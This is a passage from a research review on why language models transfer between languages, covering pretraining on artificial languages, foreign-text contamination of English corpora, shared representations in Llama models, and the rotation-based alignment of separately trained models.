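| English | 85.3 | 100% | 123% |
| Portuguese | 61.3 | 119% | 146% |

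The shares follow from the perplexities. If *P* is the perplexity in Spanish after each kind of pretraining, the share of English's gain that an L1 recovers is

(ln *P*<sub>random</sub> − ln *P*<sub>L1</sub>) / (ln *P*<sub>random</sub> − ln *P*<sub>English</sub>)

Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, code recovers (6.20 − 4.94) / (6.20 − 4.45) = 0.72 of English's gain. The logarithm is the prediction error that training reduces. In plain perplexity, code would recover 87 percent of the gain, but that scale treats a fall from 493 to 408 as equal to a fall from 170 to 85, even though the second halves the number of words the model is choosing among.

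Brackets alone helped about 60 percent as much as English, and code came close to Turkish, the least helpful of the 11 other human languages tested. But every human language helped more than any of the non-linguistic data. Code also contains some language, since programmers name variables with words like "result" and "sum", and a model can learn which of these words occur together.

These shares of English's gain also depend on the baseline, and random words may be too weak a baseline because a network trained on them learns to ignore context. Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), in *Pretraining with Artificial Language*, found that a frozen LSTM did worse after training on random words than with its original random weights. If the baseline were instead an untrained LSTM with a perplexity of 300 in Spanish, for example, code would provide 61 percent of English's gain, nested brackets 45 percent and music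 13 percent. But the music corpus had 23 million tokens and the code corpus 9.5 million, compared with 100 million for each human language, so longer corpora might have raised their shares.

### Does nesting matter?

Models trained on flat brackets did as well as those trained on nested brackets, which is surprising if the useful skill is handling phrases inside phrases. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky suggest that linking pairs of tokens matters more than hierarchy.

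Ri and Tsuruoka thought brackets with identical opening and closing tokens were too unlike language, where the two words in a grammatical relation, such as "I" and "am", are usually different. They gave each pair distinct opening and closing tokens, such as "<5" and "5>". They pretrained small three-layer networks on single artificial sentences, froze them, and learned embeddings for English. The transformers' perplexity was 160.6 after pretraining on nested pairs and 175.7 after flat ones. (The paper also prints 175.7 for the LSTM trained on nested pairs, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.) When the two tokens in a pair were identical, nesting gave no consistent advantage.

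They also pretrained masked models and used them to parse English sentences. Nested pairs again helped more than flat ones. Another artificial language had no pairs, but each sentence had a random "topic" that made some words more likely than others. Pretraining on it helped autoregressive models predict English words but didn't help the masked models parse. Evidently, learning that words in a sentence share a topic is useful for prediction, but parsing needs something closer to grammar.

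To find out why nesting helped, Ri and Tsuruoka tested how much information each output vector contains about the surrounding words. They fed the frozen networks random sequences and trained linear classifiers to recover the word at a fixed distance, such as two places to the left. In the masked models, nested training preserved much more information about the two nearest words on each side than flat training did. They propose that part of what transfers between languages is "position-aware context dependence", the knowledge that neighbours at particular positions carry information about a token. For instance, a word after "the" is likely to belong to a noun phrase. A network that gathers such information would be useful for any language once it has new embeddings for that language's words.

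They offer this as a tentative answer, and their results only partly support it. Autoregressive models trained on nested pairs predicted English better than those trained on the other artificial languages, but they were not always the best at recovering nearby words.

Nesting may have helped only because it puts related tokens closer together. In Ri and Tsuruoka's nested sentences, the opening and closing tokens of a pair are adjacent at least 60 percent of the time. In their flat sentences the order is random, so only about 10 percent of pairs are adjacent in a sentence of 20 tokens. Attending to neighbouring tokens was therefore useful far more often in the nested data.

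In a follow-up, *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) controlled for the distance between paired brackets and got the opposite result. They trained transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a billion tokens of brackets, with distinct opening and closing tokens. The crossing pairs had the same distribution of distances as the nested ones. They then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In all three languages, models trained on crossing brackets had lower perplexity than models trained on nested ones. Letting 1 percent of the brackets in a nested corpus cross lowered perplexity by 5 points on average, and letting 10 percent cross lowered it by 9.

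The two studies also differ in network size and in whether the body stayed frozen, so distance may not be the whole explanation. But together they give little reason to think that a network has to learn strict nesting before its layers are useful for a human language. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky call perplexity a coarse measure, which can't show whether crossing brackets helped with grammar or with meaning.

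### What the embeddings can do with a body trained on brackets

Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, looked at narrower abilities. They pretrained an 8-million-parameter transformer on nested brackets, crossing brackets, or a "shuffled" version of the crossing brackets in which each stretch of 16 tokens uses only eight bracket types. To predict the next token in the shuffled version, the model has to infer which eight types are in use and track which have already appeared. They then trained new embeddings on simple English stories.

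Their test has 12 categories of ten questions each, such as whether "barks" or "bark" completes "The dog in the yard … every morning". The score is the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so zero means no preference. The table shows scores in some of the categories for models where only the embeddings are new, next to a model of the same size trained entirely on English.

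| Ability | Nested | Crossing | Shuffled | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| subject-verb agreement | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| prepositions | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| order of events | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| emotions | −0.08 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| understanding a story | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| average of all 12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On average, the bracket-trained models reached about a third of the English model's score. They did best on agreement and prepositions, where nearby words often determine the answer, and showed almost no grasp of emotions or stories. Each category had only ten questions, so individual category scores are unreliable. The bracket-trained models beat the English one on ethics, probably because the answers to those questions are words like "never" or "always", which a model can choose without understanding the sentence.

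Lower prediction error didn't guarantee better answers. Shuffled brackets gave a lower error on English text (2.4) than crossing brackets (2.7) or nested brackets (2.8), but the lowest average score on the questions. Training on English from scratch gave an error of 1.2. The shuffled version scored higher than the others only after the researchers also retrained the last layer on English, with 0.23 against 0.22 for crossing brackets.

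Budnikov and Yamshchikov found no sign that the models sorted English words into "opening" and "closing" ones. They compare the frozen body to a reservoir, a fixed pool of computations, and the embeddings are trained to use whichever ones help. This adds to the doubt about the embedding-swap experiments on English BERT, where the new embeddings may also have used the frozen body in ways that have little to do with what it originally learned. But the study didn't test a body trained on a different human language or an untrained one, so it can't show how much of the score either would reach.

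### When every weight can change

In most recent work, researchers train a model briefly on artificial data, a stage they call pre-pretraining, and then pretrain it on ordinary text without freezing any weights. This tests only whether the artificial data provide a good starting point, but it allows much larger models.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, found that training a billion-parameter model on crossing brackets for 500 steps before English let it reach the same prediction error with 33 percent fewer tokens in total. Brackets also made a smaller model better at telling grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones, while the same number of extra steps on English did not. Random strings made prediction worse, so the benefit didn't come from just any earlier training. The researchers also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered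 most for brackets. After training on English, the model did better with only those heads than with a random half, which suggests that it had reused them.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) tried a wider range of data on a 12-layer model before training it on equal amounts of English, Dutch and Chinese. Besides piano music and protein sequences, they used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule updates each cell in a row according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The model reads one row after another and has to infer the rule. They also generated sentences from a grammar of 2,664 rules extracted from parsed English newspaper text, and replaced the words with arbitrary numbers.

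Training first on music, the artificial grammar or the simpler automata clearly lowered the prediction error on human language. With the best first stages, the model needed only about 60 percent as many tokens, counting both stages, to match one that had started from random weights. Training first on random numbers also helped a little, so part of the gain must come from something unspecific, such as better-scaled weights.

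The benefits hardly showed on tests of grammar, reading, knowledge and inference. Training first on English Wikipedia raised the average score by 1.2 points on tests without fine-tuning and by 1.3 points on tests with it. The best non-linguistic data, the simpler automata, raised it by 0.4 and 0.7 points, and both estimates were compatible with no effect. The other kinds of data had effects near zero. Wikipedia also lowered the prediction error far more than any of the other data did.

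However, English was one of the three languages in the second stage, so training on English Wikipedia gave the model extra practice in a language it was about to learn. A fair test of cross-lingual transfer would have used a fourth language, such as Finnish. The Dutch results are more relevant because Dutch scores also rose after the English stage but did not reliably rise after any non-linguistic stage.

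Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, report the opposite ranking. In their models, 164 million tokens from cellular automata were a better first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of natural language. The amount of text that follows may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues then trained their models on as much text as is considered optimal for their size, so starting with similar text added little. Veitsman and colleagues had only about 350 million tokens for all three languages, which makes additional text more valuable. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) partly supports this explanation. When only 100 million different tokens of natural language were available, training on them several times worked better than training on any artificial data.

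The gains are also unstable. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, 2026) repeated the bracket experiment on languages from four families and found that the results depended heavily on the setup and the random starting values. However, small models that used one of the study's two tokenizers gained consistently in most of the languages.

### A skill at finding earlier tokens

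The best evidence for a general sequence skill comes from Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of text. Training them first on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten general tests by 0.8 to 1.4 points in the models with up to 3 billion parameters, and by 0.6 points in the largest. At 3 billion parameters, it reduced the ordinary training needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

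The models didn't reliably get better at judging whether sentences were grammatical. Across 12 combinations of model size and training text, only one showed a gain larger than its fluctuation during training. But in all 12, the models got better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. The general tests that improved most consistently also require information from earlier in the text.

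Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude from experiments with artificial data that the useful skill is retrieving a particular earlier position. Training on cellular automata, which have no nested structure, helped about as much as training on brackets. To predict a cell, the model has to find the matching place in the previous row, just as it has to find the opening bracket for a closing one. Training the model to copy a list without its duplicates, which requires knowing whether a token has appeared but not where, lowered the average by 7.2 points. Four tasks can't establish the conclusion firmly, since the harmful one differs from the others in more than its demand for retrieval.

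Such a skill would be as useful in Hindi as in English, and it could account for some of the benefit Gogoulou and colleagues found when they started English training from models trained on other languages. It is less clear how much of the transfer it explains when the model's body is frozen, because Yamaguchi and colleagues let every weight adapt to English.

### What only human language supplies

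On word prediction with a frozen body, training on artificial or musical data gives roughly a third to three quarters of the benefit of training on English, or less when measured against a stronger baseline. On tests of understanding, the non-linguistic first stages used by Veitsman and colleagues gave no reliable share of English's benefit. None of these studies puts a body trained on music or brackets through the embedding swap and then tests it on XNLI or XQuAD, so we don't know how close a bracket-trained body would come to the English body's 61.1 on XQuAD.

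Grammar may explain the rest. In the 2020 experiment, perplexity was lower when the L1 was closer to Spanish on 49 features of syntax, and this distance explained 78 percent of the variation. Shared words can't be the reason, because the vocabularies were disjoint. But Portuguese words also match Spanish ones more closely in meaning than Turkish words do, and the Portuguese and Spanish Wikipedias may cover more of the same subjects. The pattern also doesn't always appear. When Ri and Tsuruoka tested frozen bodies on single English sentences, those trained on English, Spanish and Japanese did about equally well, and all did better than those trained on artificial languages.

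Grammar without meaning was also a poor substitute for text. In the experiment by Veitsman and colleagues, sentences built from meaningless numbers using English grammar rules lowered prediction error no more than piano music did. This suggests that much of the advantage of real text comes from which words go together and what they say about the world. However, the grammar they used ignored details such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Since all the weights could change, the model may also have learned English phrase structure from real text so quickly that a head start made little difference.

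For a sharper test, researchers could freeze bodies trained on different versions of the same Japanese corpus. One version would replace each word with a random word of the same grammatical type, which removes the meaning but keeps most of the grammar. Another would shuffle the words within each paragraph, which removes the grammar but keeps the topics. Researchers could then train English embeddings for each body and compare the bodies on agreement, word meaning and reading comprehension. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* already makes this kind of comparison for a single grammatical rule.

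World knowledge needs a different test, because a model may relearn real facts from the L2 text. Invented facts, like those Gaber and colleagues used for jointly trained models, would avoid this. The Japanese text could state that a made-up company sells bicycles, and the English text could mention the company without saying what it sells. If the model correctly said in English what the company sells, with only its embeddings retrained, the fact would have to come from the frozen layers, which could not have learned it from training on brackets.

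## Foreign text in supposedly monolingual training data

If an English model does well in Spanish, researchers can attribute this to its English training only if its training data contained no Spanish. But corpora labeled "English" contain some text in other languages. A model pretrained on such a corpus is therefore trained jointly on several languages to a small degree, with a shared vocabulary and perhaps some translated sentences. Its success in Spanish could come from this multilingual exposure, which a monolingual experiment is meant to exclude.

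### How much foreign text English corpora contain

Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated how much foreign text was in six corpora used to train well-known English models. They ran an automatic language classifier on every line and counted a line as foreign if the classifier's confidence in another language was above 0.6. For C4, the largest corpus, they used a sample of about 14 percent. OpenWebText in the table is a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus.

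| Training text | English tokens | Foreign tokens | Ratio to English | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 2.0 billion | 983,000 | 0.05% | 112,800 | 6,700 | 44 |
| BERT's corpus | 2.8 billion | 1.3 million | 0.05% | 233,200 | 6,700 | 60 |
| OpenWebText | 6.4 billion | 18.6 million | 0.29% | 3.4 million | 32,200 | 1,600 |
| RoBERTa's corpus | 28.3 billion | 222 million | 0.78% | 40.3 million | 1.6 million | 48,500 |

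RoBERTa's corpus shows how a tiny share becomes a lot of text. Its Spanish amounts to about 0.14 percent of its English, and

28,300,000,000 × 0.0014 ≈ 40 million tokens

That is eight times as much Spanish as Chen and colleagues used to train new embeddings for a frozen English body. The most common foreign language in RoBERTa's corpus was Albanian, with 42.5 million tokens, nearly all of them from a collection of online news.

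Blevins and Zettlemoyer also checked 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus by hand. In OpenWebText, 175 were entirely foreign, four mixed English with another language, two contained a translation, and 12 were English. The classifier did worse on a corpus of stories, where 55 of the 200 lines were English, many of them snippets of dialogue. It also usually classifies a line as English when an English sentence contains a foreign name or phrase, so the table probably misses many short foreign fragments.

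### Does the amount of leaked text predict performance?

Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested English models on predicting hidden words and tagging parts of speech, across about fifty languages. For tagging, they trained a linear classifier on each model's final vectors, and they also fully fine-tuned some of the models. RoBERTa came much closer than BERT to matching multilingual models. After fine-tuning, it trailed the multilingual model XLM-R by only 2.65 points on average.

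The more text in a language had leaked into RoBERTa's training corpus, the better RoBERTa predicted words in that language (rank correlation 0.67 for the smaller version and 0.69 for the larger). For tagging, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.67 respectively with the model fixed, and 0.51 after fine-tuning the smaller version. A language's syntactic distance from English predicted performance less well, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.35 in absolute value.

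The link was weaker for BERT, the model behind most of the early transfer experiments. Its correlations with leaked text were between 0.26 and 0.37, and syntactic distance predicted its tagging scores about equally well. BERT's training data contained little foreign text, and its tokenizer obscured some of that text by replacing anything outside its vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker. The marker replaced 60 percent of tokens in Korean and 37 percent in Thai. Because the marker is easy to predict, BERT's prediction score was better in Korean than in English, so the score means little for some scripts.

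Every classifier was trained on labelled text in the language it was tested on, so the tagging results don't measure zero-shot transfer. A baseline that gives each word its most common label, without a language model, scored 90.7 percent in Spanish and 81.1 percent in Greek. A classifier using RoBERTa with its weights fixed scored 97.7 percent in Spanish and 66.6 percent in Greek. RoBERTa's vectors were therefore less useful than the baseline for Greek, which had only 170,000 leaked tokens.

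The correlations also can't show that leaked text caused the better performance. Text in languages that are common on the web leaks more often, and many of these languages use the Latin alphabet, which an English tokenizer handles well. Blevins and Zettlemoyer note that retraining the models on purely English text would show whether it did, but they consider cleaning that much text nearly impossible.

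### Removing the text and retraining

Matta and colleagues came close to this for Japanese. To build their model of a Japanese learner of English, they deleted lines with more than four English words in a row or more than 20 Latin letters, and dropped a document if it lost more than 5 percent of its lines. These filters, together with filters for other languages, reduced the corpus from 592 billion tokens to 376 billion. They then trained one model on the filtered text and another on the unfiltered text.

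The model trained on unfiltered "Japanese" text chose the grammatical English sentence over an ungrammatical one 91.7 percent of the time. The model trained on filtered text stayed near 65 percent after 100 billion tokens, where guessing would score 50. The two models were about equally good at Japanese grammar, so the filtered one wasn't worse overall. Most of the unfiltered model's English ability therefore came from English text in its training data.

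This result is compatible with the claim that Japanese training yields abstractions that fit English. A model can't apply an agreement rule to English verbs if it hasn't learned which forms are singular, however general its grammar is. The remaining 15 points above chance could come from general features or from the short phrases that the filter let through, such as "stay at home order".

Leaked text can also include translations, which link two languages directly. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) found over 30 million translated sentence pairs between English and 44 other languages in the training data of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, though only 0.34 percent of the text passages contained one. The number of passages with translations in a language correlated at 0.94 with the number of passages wholly in that language. The same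 may hold for other web corpora, so the correlations for RoBERTa could partly reflect accidental translations.

To measure the effect, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on about 105 billion tokens each, removing one kind of text after another and replacing it with text from the remaining data. The table shows the models' BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

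| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| all | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| all mixed-language passages removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

The larger English-only model still translated to some extent, but only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. Briakou and colleagues suggest that it used foreign text that the filters had missed, or similarities between languages that share a script. If the filters missed one token in a thousand, the model would have been trained on about 105 million foreign tokens. The experiment therefore can't show that training on English alone was enough for translation, but it suggests that larger models learn more from weak signals, so leakage that is harmless in a small model may matter in a large one.

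Accidental translations seem to matter more for matching words than for matching whole sentences. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). When they removed the documents that mixed the two languages, about 2 percent of the text, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents with translations raised it to 20.2, while restoring only those that switched languages without translating raised it to 12.4.

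Some of that drop came from models answering in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, the model trained without mixed documents wrote German only 44 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the model trained on everything. But its translations were also much worse when it did write German.

In the middle layers, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was its own translation 92.5 percent of the time without mixed documents and 93.7 percent with them. For single words, the figure fell from 68.7 to 55.1 percent. Shao and colleagues also report that understanding and reasoning hardly changed. The XNLI scores are poor evidence for this because they were between 41 and 47 percent in every condition, not far above chance. The sentence matches are more convincing, but these models still trained on billions of tokens in both languages, with a shared vocabulary.

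Training data can contain translations even when an experiment is designed to leave them out. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model trained on nine languages with no parallel text added on purpose, and reports that small amounts got in anyway.

### Which earlier results are most exposed

The objection is strongest against published models tested in another language with their original vocabulary. Sakajo and colleagues used RoBERTa's F1 of 89.6 on German names as a baseline, but RoBERTa had already been trained on 37.8 million German tokens. That may be one reason its score fell with a new German vocabulary.

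Foreign text may also have affected the experiments by de Souza and colleagues. Their German, Portuguese and Vietnamese models kept their original vocabularies and did surprisingly well on English questions. According to Blevins and Zettlemoyer, de Souza and colleagues mention foreign text in their corpora but assume there was too little to matter. Web text in any language is likely to contain some English, so the models may have had a head start in English that they lacked in each other's languages.

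Leakage can't explain every success of this kind. In *Towards Best Practices for Training Multilingual Dense Retrieval Models*, Zhang, Ogueji and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned English BERT on questions and passages in the test language, so that it could find the passage that answers a question. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. BERT scored 0.58 in Arabic and 0.45 in Swahili, compared with 0.37 and 0.40 for a tuned keyword search. Its pretraining corpus contained only about 5,300 tokens of Arabic and 60 of Swahili.

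In Korean and Thai, the score was about 0.01. BERT's tokenizer replaces a large share of the text in these languages with the unknown marker, compared with less than 1 percent in Arabic. Whether the tokenizer could represent the characters evidently mattered more than whether the language was in BERT's training data. But fine-tuning may mainly have taught BERT to look for tokens that occur in both the question and the passage, which requires little knowledge of either language.

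Foreign text in the training data is somewhat less of a concern for de Vries and Nissim's experiments with GPT-2, because they gave the model new embeddings for Italian and Dutch. The rest of the model had probably still been trained on some text in both languages, however. OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data, contains 1.6 million tokens of Italian and 255,000 of Dutch. The Italian text might have contributed to the Italian model's better grammar, along with the similarity between Italian and English word order.

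Models trained on a single Wikipedia have been exposed to much less text in other languages. The main example is the English BERT of Artetxe and colleagues, which also received an entirely new vocabulary for each L2. The embeddings for that vocabulary started from random values, so the model could not have reused any vectors for Spanish tokens that it had learned from stray Spanish in the English Wikipedia. But its body kept its weights, so anything the body had learned about processing Spanish sentences could still have helped.

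Foreign text in the training data is unlikely to explain the results, given the estimated amounts. The model did as well on XNLI in Swahili as in Hindi, although the English Wikipedia contains an estimated 44 tokens of Swahili and 6,700 of Hindi. On XQuAD, it did nearly as well in Russian as in Spanish, although the English Wikipedia contains over six times as much Spanish as Russian. The estimates are rough, since they miss short phrases and come from the copy of Wikipedia used for RoBERTa, but they are very unlikely to be wrong by the several orders of magnitude needed for leakage to account for these scores.

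English text can also leak into the other language's training data. Artetxe and colleagues trained the new Hindi embeddings on Hindi Wikipedia, which contains English names and titles. The English body already predicts English phrases well, so training could quickly find suitable vectors for the new tokens in those phrases, which could then help it find vectors for the surrounding Hindi words. This would make it less certain that Hindi text alone can connect the new vocabulary to the body. It wouldn't weaken the evidence that the body's computations work for Hindi, because the body stayed frozen during the Hindi training.

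A cleaner experiment should be feasible for languages with their own script. Researchers could remove every Devanagari character from the English corpus and every Latin letter from the Hindi one without needing a language classifier. Matta and colleagues' filter already discards documents with too many characters from scripts such as Cyrillic. Hindi written in Latin letters would remain in the English corpus, but it should be rare in a source like Wikipedia.

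Models built for research can also be trained on data with little contamination. In the corpora Zhou and colleagues audited, English made up at most 0.1 percent of the sampled lines for each of their nine main languages.

### Models trained mostly on English

Large models whose training text is mostly English fall between monolingual and deliberately multilingual ones. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, of which 89.7 percent were English and 0.17 percent German. The German portion still amounts to 3.4 billion tokens, more than all the English in BERT's corpus.

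*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined whether Llama 2 translates other languages into English internally. In one test, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", and the model had to supply the Chinese word for "flower". The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the vectors in earlier layers, to see which word each layer would predict if the network ended there.

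In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no relevant word stood out in the first 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese one from layer 41 to 70, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. This pattern is not enough to show that the model translates through English, because the logit lens detects only the part of a vector that affects the next word. Wendler and colleagues found that this part was small in the middle layers. They propose that these layers represent concepts in a form closer to English words than to Chinese ones.

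In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by changing the vectors. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 several prompts containing the word for one concept, such as "book", in different languages, and averaged the vectors at that word. They then inserted the average into a prompt that asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The model answered with the Chinese word for "book", and gave it a higher probability than when the vectors came from a single prompt.

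If the model represented "book" separately in each language, averaging should have produced a mixture the model couldn't use. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no improvement, so the gain came from combining languages. The result also held for six other models. But the experiment tested only simple concepts, so it doesn't show how the models treat words without a close equivalent in other languages.

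*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* looks for similar sharing in grammar. It studies Llama 3, whose training text was over 90 percent English, and Aya 23, which Cohere built for 23 languages. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. They trained classifiers to detect properties such as number, gender and tense in each language, then identified the 32 features that most affected each classifier.

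For the same property, up to half of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama 3 classifiers to 61 percent, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64 percent. Changing a single feature during translation could also switch a sentence from present to past tense, although such changes often failed for some properties and sometimes produced nonsense.

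These experiments are good evidence that the finished models share concepts and grammatical features between languages, but every explanation of transfer predicts this. Llama 2 could have connected German to English through shared tokens, joint training or accidental translations, or because its English training had already produced features that fit German. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* proposes that English training makes later languages easier to learn, but doesn't test this.

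Accidental translations matter especially for the experiments by Wendler, Dumas and their colleagues, which rely on translating single words. When Shao and colleagues removed mixed-language documents, including translations from online dictionaries, the model's ability to match single words across languages suffered most. To identify the cause of the shared features, researchers would have to retrain a model like Llama 2 without German, then check which of those features still appeared when it processed English and whether it could use them for German once given new German embeddings.

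## Comparing models trained separately on different languages

A stricter test of the monolingual explanation is to compare two models that share no training text, tokens or weights, such as one trained on English and one on German. If both arrange translated sentences the same way, joint training can't be the reason.

Researchers compare the two models by checking whether rotating one model's vectors brings them close to the other's. They can't match the vectors number by number, because each network starts from random weights. The first of the 768 numbers in a vector therefore has no fixed meaning, and even two models trained on the same English text would use it differently. But the vectors can still be arranged in the same way, with the same sentences close together and at the same angles.

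### Rotating one set of vectors onto another

The method comes from work on static word vectors. In 2013, as Wu and colleagues recount, researchers noticed that word vectors trained separately on different languages form similar shapes. They used a bilingual dictionary to fit a map that placed translations close together, and the map also aligned words that weren't in the dictionary. Later methods started with only the numerals as a dictionary, or no dictionary at all. Other researchers then found the shapes less alike than people had thought, especially for distantly related languages.

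Let *X* be a matrix with the vector of one English sentence in each row, and let *Y* hold the vectors of the German translations in the same order. The Procrustes method finds the matrix *W* that brings *XW* as close as possible to *Y*, under the condition that *W*<sup>T</sup>*W* = *I*. This condition allows only rotations and reflections. The solution takes two steps:

*X*<sup>T</sup>*Y* = *U*Σ*V*<sup>T</sup>

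*W* = *UV*<sup>T</sup>

The first step, a singular value decomposition, splits *X*<sup>T</sup>*Y* into a rotation *U*, a stretch Σ along the axes and another rotation *V*<sup>T</sup> (either rotation may include a reflection). The second step drops the stretch. Here is an example with three sentences and vectors of two numbers.

| Sentence | English vector | German vector | English vector after rotation |
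|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

*X*<sup>T</sup>*Y* has the rows (0, 4) and (−6, 0). The stretch factors are 4 and 6, and leaving them out gives a *W* with the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. For the first sentence,

(−1, −1)*W* = −1 × (0, 1) − 1 × (−1, 0) = (1, −1)

The first two rotated vectors are each one unit from their German translations, because the German model places those sentences farther apart and a rotation can't change the distance between vectors. But each rotated vector is closer to its own translation than to the other German sentences. A rotation can therefore match every sentence to its translation and still leave large errors in the vectors.

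### Monolingual BERTs in five languages

Wu and colleagues trained eight-layer masked models separately on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese. Rotation aligned the models' whole-word embeddings across languages slightly better than it aligned those of fastText, a standard set of static word vectors.

They also tested whether layers trained on one model's vectors would work with another's. They froze the lower layers of the English model, put four new layers and a task-specific layer on top, and trained these on English examples of name recognition or parsing. Then they ran Chinese sentences through the lower layers of the Chinese model, rotated the resulting vectors into the English space and passed them to the newly trained layers. They fitted the rotation using words that a program had matched in 10,000 translated sentences.

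Zero-shot transfer between separately trained models worked fairly well after their vectors were aligned with a rotation, and it worked best with vectors from the middle layers. Jointly trained models did better in every case except English–French parsing. Their advantage was larger for identifying names than for parsing, so grammar may be easier to align with a rotation than information about particular people and places. Artetxe and colleagues concluded the opposite from their embedding swap, though the two experiments test quite different things.

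To compare models without fitting a map, the researchers used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. After subtracting each model's average vector, they computed

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖² / (‖*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*‖ ‖*Y*<sup>T</sup>*Y*‖)

where ‖*A*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *A*. The same number results from making a table for each model of the inner products between all pairs of sentences, and then taking the cosine between the two tables. CKA is 1 if the models' vectors differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

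In the three-sentence example, CKA is 52 / (√40 × √100) = 0.82. If we mispair the sentences by moving each German vector down one row and the last one to the top, CKA rises to 0.92. With so few sentences, a wrong pairing can score as high as the right one, so researchers usually shuffle the sentences of one language and compute CKA again as a control.

Wu and colleagues found that, by this measure, separately trained models were only slightly less similar across languages than jointly trained ones. Networks with random weights were less similar than either. The gap between joint and separate training shrank as the languages became more distant.

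### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that separate models might agree because networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world.

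They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. It applies to models that learn to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together. With enough data, the inner product of the two vectors approaches, up to a constant,

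log [*P*(*a* | *b*) / *P*(*a*)]

Suppose "barks" occurs in 1 percent of all passages but in 20 percent of passages that contain "dog". The expression is then log 20, or about 3.0. If "ladra" and "perro" have the same frequencies in Spanish text, the two Spanish vectors must have the same inner product as the two English ones. Rotations don't change inner products, so by this argument the two languages' sets of vectors should match except for a rotation.

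The proof assumes that every event has exactly one counterpart in each kind of data. Translated sentences come closer to this than images and captions do, but many words have no single equivalent in another language. Language models are also trained to predict words, which is a different objective from the one in the proof.

Most of Huh and colleagues' evidence concerns images. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones were more alike. Better language models also matched vision models more closely in which items they placed near each other, when the vision models were given Wikipedia images and the language models were given the captions. But the match reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

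Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested the stronger claim that vectors can be translated between two models without any matched examples. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their system, vec2vec, received vectors for a million passages from one model and for a million different passages from another. It learned to map both sets into a common space, and from there into either model's space. Other networks were trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec was trained to make them fail. It was also trained to recover the original vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the inner products between vectors.

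On new text from the same source, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated vector 82 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, accuracy was 1 to 60 percent for pairs built on different base networks. In the pair examined, removing any one of the tested constraints lowered accuracy from 91 percent to about zero, so every part of the method seems necessary. Training was unstable, so the reported results are the best of several attempts. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same purpose.

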